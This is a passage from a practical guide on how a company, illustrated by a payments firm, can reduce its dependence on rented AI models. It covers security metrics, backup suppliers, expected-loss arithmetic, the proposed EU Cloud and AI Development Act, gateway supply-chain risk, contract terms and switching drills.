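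| Measure | How to get it | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Internet-facing systems without an owner | Compare an outside scan with the company's records every week | None |
| Hours from a critical patch's release to its installation | Record the slowest tenth of internet-facing systems, since an average hides them | Under 24 |
| Administrator accounts that accept a password alone | Check the account settings | None |
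| Time from break-in to isolation | Run unannounced exercises, including one at night | Under 2 hours |
| Serious flaws in the company's own code past their repair date | Count them every month | None by the end of May |
| How far an attacking AI agent gets | Have professional testers run an open-weight model against a copy of the network | Fewer steps each quarter |

The last measure is the closest to a real attack. Testers should count the steps the agent completes, as AISI does, because a pass-or-fail score leaves out most of the progress. AISI reports that Mythos Preview finished the institute's earlier 32-step attack in only three of ten attempts, but completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

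The company should run the test twice each quarter, once with the same model as before and once with the newest one it can download. If the old model gets less far than it did last quarter, the defences have improved. If the new model gets further than the old one did last quarter, attackers are improving faster than the company, and it should make the remaining repairs sooner.

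## Deciding how much backup to pay for

A company can suddenly lose a supplier even if it has fixed every weakness in its own network. It can protect itself with a fallback, a tested substitute that a system can switch to when the first supplier stops supplying it. A fallback costs money every year, even if it is never needed, so the company has to decide which kind to buy and how much to spend.

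### Five kinds of backup

| Backup | Protects against | Leaves exposed | Main costs | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second developer in the same country | One developer's bankruptcy, outage or new terms, or an order against it alone | An order to all the country's developers, or a fault in a cloud that both use | A second set of instructions and quality tests | Block the first developer and do a normal day's work |
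| Developer under another government | Most orders from the first government | Foreign chips or clouds underneath, and orders from the second government | The same, plus legal and security reviews | Block every supplier from the first country |
| Open-weight model on the company's own servers | Remote withdrawal by anyone | Broken hardware, departing staff, or a ban on using the model | Servers, electricity and staff, even in quiet years | Disconnect it from the internet and run it at peak load |
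| European or national cloud | An order to an American cloud operator | Closed American models it may not offer, and deliveries of new chips | Moving the system, and often fewer features | Rebuild the system there from the company's own copies |
| Manual process | The loss of all AI | Anything beyond what staff can handle | Training and temporary workers | Work without AI for a day each quarter |

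The second developer will probably be American unless the company deliberately looks elsewhere, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominate business use of models.

Buying the same model through a second cloud helps with an outage at the first, but not with an order against the model, which can apply on every cloud, as MarketScale's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* points out.

A company that hosts its own model also has to fix the technical problems that a supplier would otherwise handle. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined failures reported by users of three open model families. Faults in the surrounding infrastructure or the users' own configuration caused 58% of the failures for DeepSeek, 73% for Qwen and 74% for Llama. A company with one overworked engineer may therefore have its own server go down more often than it would lose access to a rented model, though usually for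 a shorter time.

The manual process is the only backup that needs no AI supplier. Staff could not answer every letter that the payments company's assistant handles, but they could deal with fraud and missing payments while other customers wait. The company should decide in advance which cases come first.

### Why two suppliers can fail together

A common cause is a single event, such as a government order, that disables several suppliers together. Let *c* be the yearly chance of an order that hits every supplier in a country, and *p* the chance of losing one particular supplier in a year without such an order. The chance of losing all service is then:

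one supplier: c + (1 − c)p

two suppliers in the same country: c + (1 − c)p²

two suppliers in independent countries: [c + (1 − c)p]²

Adding a second supplier in the same country squares *p* but does not change *c*, the chance of an order that covers all suppliers there. However many American suppliers a company uses, its risk therefore cannot fall below *c*.

Suppose the payments company sets *c* at 3% and *p* at 5% for its customer-service assistant. It expects a loss of service to last 18 days, about as long as the June suspension, and to cost €200,000 a day, or €3.6 million in all.

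| Suppliers | Yearly chance of losing all service | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 7.85% | €283,000 |
| Two in one country | 3.24% | €117,000 |
| Two in independent countries | 0.62% | €22,000 |

A third American developer would save only about €8,000 more a year, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common cause.

The company can now compare these losses with the cost of each backup. The costs below are illustrative and assume that the company's own server has a 5% chance of a long failure and that a European cloud carries the same risks as a foreign developer.

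| Backup | Yearly cost | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €283,000 | €283,000 |
| Second American developer | €40,000 | €117,000 | €157,000 |
| French developer | €90,000 | €22,000 | €112,000 |
| Open-weight model on the company's servers | €250,000 | €14,000 | €264,000 |
| Open-weight model on a European cloud | €120,000 | €22,000 | €142,000 |
| Staff who can answer a quarter of the letters | €30,000 | €212,000 | €242,000 |

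On these figures, the French developer is the best choice, and a dedicated server is barely better than no backup. The server would be a better option if it also did useful work every day.

The expected loss of €283,000 a year is an average. In most years the company will lose nothing, but occasionally it will lose €3.6 million. If one such loss could bankrupt the company, it is reasonable to pay more for backup than the backup saves on average, as with fire insurance.

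### How far to trust the figures

All the inputs are guesses, and *c* is the weakest. Businesses have rented language models in large numbers for about four years, and the US government has never cut off all American developers together in that time. It came closest in June 2026, when it restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Four years is too short to estimate the chance of a rare event well. Even if the true chance of a cutoff were 53% a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no cutoffs in four years.

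Changing *c* shows which decisions depend on it.

| Chance of a country-wide order | Yearly saving from a second American developer | Extra saving if the second developer is in an independent country |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €169,000 | €32,000 |
| 3% | €166,000 | €95,000 |
| 10% | €154,000 | €292,000 |

The saving from having a second developer hardly changes with *c*, so the company can add one without agreeing on the politics. Whether that developer should be foreign depends heavily on *c*. The French developer costs €50,000 a year more than the American one, and is worth it if *c* is above about 1.6%, or roughly one order every 60 years. A board can judge whether the risk is above or below that level more easily than it can estimate the risk exactly.

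**Losing both suppliers matters only when their outages overlap.** The €22,000 figure assumes that if both independent suppliers fail in the same year, they fail on the same days. If the two 18-day outages fell on random dates, they would overlap by 18² ÷ 365 ≈ 0.9 days on average, and the expected loss would be about €1,100. This correction hardly changes the figure for two American suppliers, because one order would stop both on the same day.

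A more dangerous assumption is that suppliers in the two countries fail independently. A French developer may rent an American cloud, or an American order may start a trade dispute in which European governments retaliate. A 1% yearly chance of an event that stops both suppliers at once would add €36,000 to the expected loss, more than the original €22,000.

**Switching takes time too.** If the company needs two days to switch to its French developer, the delays add about €29,000 a year to the expected loss. If it needs 18 days or more, the second developer does not reduce the loss from an 18-day suspension. The company's register lists three months for switching to the assistant's untested substitute, and DoorDash thought switching one of its models could take up to six months. Many backups of this kind would therefore be useless on the day of an order.

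Having an older model that stays available changes how much backup to pay for more than any of this. If every government order leaves older models running, as the June order did, and an older model can do 90% of the assistant's work, an order costs €20,000 a day. Losing a supplier for other reasons, such as bankruptcy, still costs €200,000 a day.

| Suppliers | Expected loss if orders stop everything | Expected loss if older models stay available |
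|---|---|---|
| One | €283,000 | €185,000 |
| Two in one country | €117,000 | €20,000 |
| Two in independent countries | €22,000 | €10,000 |

A foreign developer now saves only €10,000 more than a second American one, which doesn't justify the extra €50,000 it costs. The choice therefore depends on the kind of order the company expects. Two American developers with older models ready are the better choice if it expects controls on the newest models, and a foreign developer is better if it expects a wider dispute between governments. The June case supports expecting controls on the newest models, but it is only one case.

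### Sovereign AI and cloud programmes

Governments that worry about the same dependency are paying for "sovereign" AI, which they can keep running under their own laws. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the Anthropic suspension, the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) to encourage it. The proposal says that three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, while EU providers have had about 15% since 2022. It warns that "unilateral decisions by third-country actors" could disrupt service.

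The act aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. It would also sort clouds into four assurance levels. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) describes each level's requirements, and the last column below lists what could remain American under those requirements.

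| Level | Main requirements | What could still be American |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | The owner, the software and the chips |
| 2 | Operating staff in the EU too, and protection against foreign sanctions and trade controls | The same |
| 3 | A provider owned and controlled in the EU, or in an approved country | Some software, and the chips |
| 4 | No exception for approved countries, and effective control over all software components | The chips |

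The second level is meant to protect against the orders this section discusses, but an American-owned provider may be unable to offer that protection because American law still binds its parent company. The third level excludes providers with an American parent. The Commission could approve an outside country for that level only if, among other conditions, the country cannot compel cloud providers to degrade or disrupt their services, so the United States seems unlikely to qualify.

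A private company can't rely on the act yet. It was still a proposal on 18 November 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The act's levels would apply to clouds that serve the public sector, though the Commission could later require assessments from important private firms in areas such as energy and health.

**The programmes also use a lot of American technology.** The Research Service says that American firms dominate almost all major layers of software in Europe. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, sells a sovereign cloud that runs Google's software. JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany that researchers use to train AI models, runs on Nvidia chips. Britain has announced a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, but Mishcon de Reya judged in June, in *Who pulls the plug* (2026), that no British model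 competed with Fable 5.

Some critics who want more European independence think the act would not provide it. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion, 2026) finds the act more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build an open European alternative. *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech* (Lauwereys, 2026) reports a warning from CISPE, an association of cloud providers, that most independent European providers can't meet the conditions. The Commission answered that sovereignty depends on the technology in a service, not the provider's nationality, which fits poorly with the ownership rule at level 3. CISPE's members want easier conditions for themselves, but their objection is plausible because if few European firms qualify, public bodies may choose American ones at the lower levels.

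The payments company needs to know how long each part would keep working if American suppliers stopped serving it on the same day. A cloud run by an American subsidiary could stop within hours. A European-owned cloud with American software could probably keep running, but each week without security updates would make it riskier. Installed Nvidia chips would work for years, although the cloud could not easily replace or add to them. A European-owned cloud is therefore a good backup for an 18-day suspension but a poor one for a five-year embargo.

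The company also needs a model to run there. An open-weight American model such as Amazon's Ergo would work, but a sovereign cloud that only resells access to a closed American model would lose the model if its developer switched it off.

A company has little reason to wait for its own country to build everything. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that several together could keep some freedom of choice. A company can do the same on a smaller scale by using a model from one country and a cloud from another, as long as the combination doesn't need both countries' permission to work.

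### Whether splitting suppliers adds risk

Each extra supplier gives attackers another way in. Companies that use several suppliers often send their requests through a gateway, a program that chooses the supplier and holds the access keys for each one. On 24 March 2026 attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a popular free gateway. The code stole cloud credentials, access keys and database passwords, according to Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*.

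The infected versions of LiteLLM were available for about two and a half hours. Companies and their automated systems downloaded them more than 119,000 times, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the service that distributes Python software. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version automatically. A company that dealt directly with one AI developer would have had less reason to install LiteLLM.

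Adding suppliers makes a company less likely to lose service, since it can keep working as long as one of them does, but it makes data theft more likely, since a leak at any supplier exposes customers' data. If each supplier has an independent 2% yearly chance of leaking the data, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4% with two suppliers and 5.9% with three.

A gateway can also make an outage worse. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which a developer's service briefly failed and 100 AI agents all retried at the same fixed interval. Together they kept exceeding the service's limit, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. The usual remedy is for each agent to wait a random time that gets longer with each retry. In another case, two processes overwrote each other's record of the same conversation, and parts of the record disappeared while the monitoring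 tools showed no problem.

Different developers' models may also make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that 34 partly correct AI-written solutions to one programming problem failed in 16 different patterns, most of them from a single underlying cause. Shared mistakes matter little when a government withdraws a model, since the substitute only has to be available, but they matter more if the company uses the second model to check the first one's decisions.

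These problems don't outweigh a saving of €166,000 a year, but they are reasons to split suppliers carefully. Until the payments company needs the fallback, it can give the second developer made-up letters, so that only one developer has real customers' data. It can store each developer's key separately, keep its gateway software on one exact version, and wait three days before installing a new one, except for urgent security updates. A three-day wait would have avoided the infected LiteLLM versions.

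### Contract terms worth seeking

Standard contracts protect the supplier. Mishcon de Reya notes that most agreements with AI providers let the provider suspend service to comply with regulation. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes Anthropic's terms, which also allow suspension if one of Anthropic's own vendors cuts it off or if serving the customer would become materially more expensive. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences. Another clause that ConductAtlas quotes requires Anthropic to give 30 days' notice to end a contract for its own convenience, but lets it end one immediately if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service.

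A customer could ask for these changes:

- Notice of any order that affects the service, as soon as the law allows, with the models and users it covers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* already promise prompt notice when the law compels disclosure of a customer's confidential information, so this is a modest extension.
- A suspension no wider than the order requires, with older models left running.
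- At least 30 days to retrieve data, logs and custom settings after service stops.
- Release from minimum-spending commitments during a suspension, and the right to leave without a fee if it lasts more than ten days.
- No suspension because of higher costs without 90 days' notice.
- Reserved capacity at the fallback supplier. When a large developer stops, its customers all turn to the same few substitutes, and an account with an ordinary limit may refuse most of their requests.

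A refund would cover little of the payments company's loss. The company pays Developer A $300,000 a year, so a refund for 18 days would be about $15,000, against a loss of €3.6 million. If the company can negotiate only one or two terms, it should ask for reserved capacity and time to retrieve its data rather than refunds.

European banking guidance is a useful model even for companies it does not cover. In its guide on cloud outsourcing, the ECB (2025) explains what it expects of banks under DORA. DLA Piper's *New ECB Guidelines on Outsourcing Cloud Services*, which discusses an earlier draft, says an exit plan should cover critical milestones, tasks, the skills they require, time and cost. Banks should also plan for the provider using its right to suspend service. Jones Day's *New ECB Guide on Outsourcing Cloud Services to Cloud Service Providers* (2025) advises banks to have someone independent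 verify that their exit strategies would work.

### A switching drill

One chief executive told SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* that companies' dependence on a few models "has rarely been stress-tested". A company can test its dependence with a drill that deliberately cuts off the first supplier. The payments company should start in a test environment, then send 5% of real letters to the fallback for a day, and finally move everything for four hours. Before sending the fallback any real letters, the company should check that its policies, customer contracts and data rules allow this, as Greenberg Traurig recommends for any switch.

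The pass marks below suit this company, and others will need their own.

| What to check | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Time to switch | Customers get answers again within four hours, even on a Sunday |
| Conversation history | No loss in 300 test conversations |
| Quality | At most two percentage points more errors than Developer A on the same 500 letters |
| Capacity | Fewer than 1% of requests refused in the busiest hour of the month |
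| Independence | Works with Developer A and Cloud X both blocked |
| Security | Passes the same hijacking tests as the first model |
| Data | Staff rebuild the instructions and records from the company's own copies |
| Return | The company switches back without losing or repeating a letter |

The history test matters because a fallback model can answer politely without knowing what the customer has already said. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) staged 750 supplier failures mid-conversation. The fallback model could use earlier facts 99.2% of the time when the software passed it the whole conversation, but almost never when it received only the latest message.

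The second result follows almost by definition. Both researchers also work for a company that sells gateway software. They describe LiteLLM as forwarding the identical request, which often includes the conversation history, so existing gateways may do much better than their comparison suggests. A company is most at risk if it lets the first supplier store its conversations and sends only new messages. If it tests 300 conversations and loses none, it can be about 95% confident that the true loss rate is below 1%.

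If a cloud service suddenly fails, banks have to keep downtime and data loss within the limits in their continuity plans, according to PayTechLaw's *ECB Guide on Cloud Outsourcing*. Under the guide, banks should also have their own trained staff test recovery rather than rely only on a provider's certificates. The payments company could run its drill every six months and whenever either supplier replaces its model.

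### Common failures

An untested fallback is the most common failure and the easiest to overlook, because it looks the same on paper as a tested one. According to figures in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026), the share of enterprises running three or more model families rose from 68% to 81%. Many of these enterprises probably use each model for a different job, as the payments company does, and could not move work between models in a week.

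Other fallbacks share a part with the system they are supposed to replace, as the payments company's does with Cloud X. The shared part can also be a gateway or the login service that staff use to reach both suppliers, so the drill should block everything the company reaches through the first supplier.

Fallbacks also become less reliable over time. Access keys expire, the supplier retires the version the company tested, and the employee who wrote the instructions leaves. Staff who once answered letters by hand may also have left, so the manual process exists only in a document. The company should keep that document and the emergency phone numbers outside any account it might lose access to.

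### When to reopen the decision

The company should repeat the calculation once a year, and sooner if one of these things happens:

- A government orders any major developer, cloud operator or chipmaker to stop serving a group of customers. The company should reconsider *c* even if the order does not affect it.
- A supplier announces a retirement date for the older model that the company counts on. The case for a foreign supplier then becomes stronger.
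- One supplier buys another, or moves onto the cloud that the other uses.
- The assistant takes on new work, such as paying refunds, that raises the daily loss by more than a quarter.
- The yearly cost of self-hosting falls below about €98,000. On the figures above, it would then be cheaper than the French developer.
- A drill fails, or more than six months pass without one.
- The EU adopts the Cloud and AI Development Act or extends its assessments to the company's industry.
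- A new customer's contract forbids the fallback, for example because it is a Chinese model. The company should find out before it signs, while it can still negotiate an exception for emergencies.
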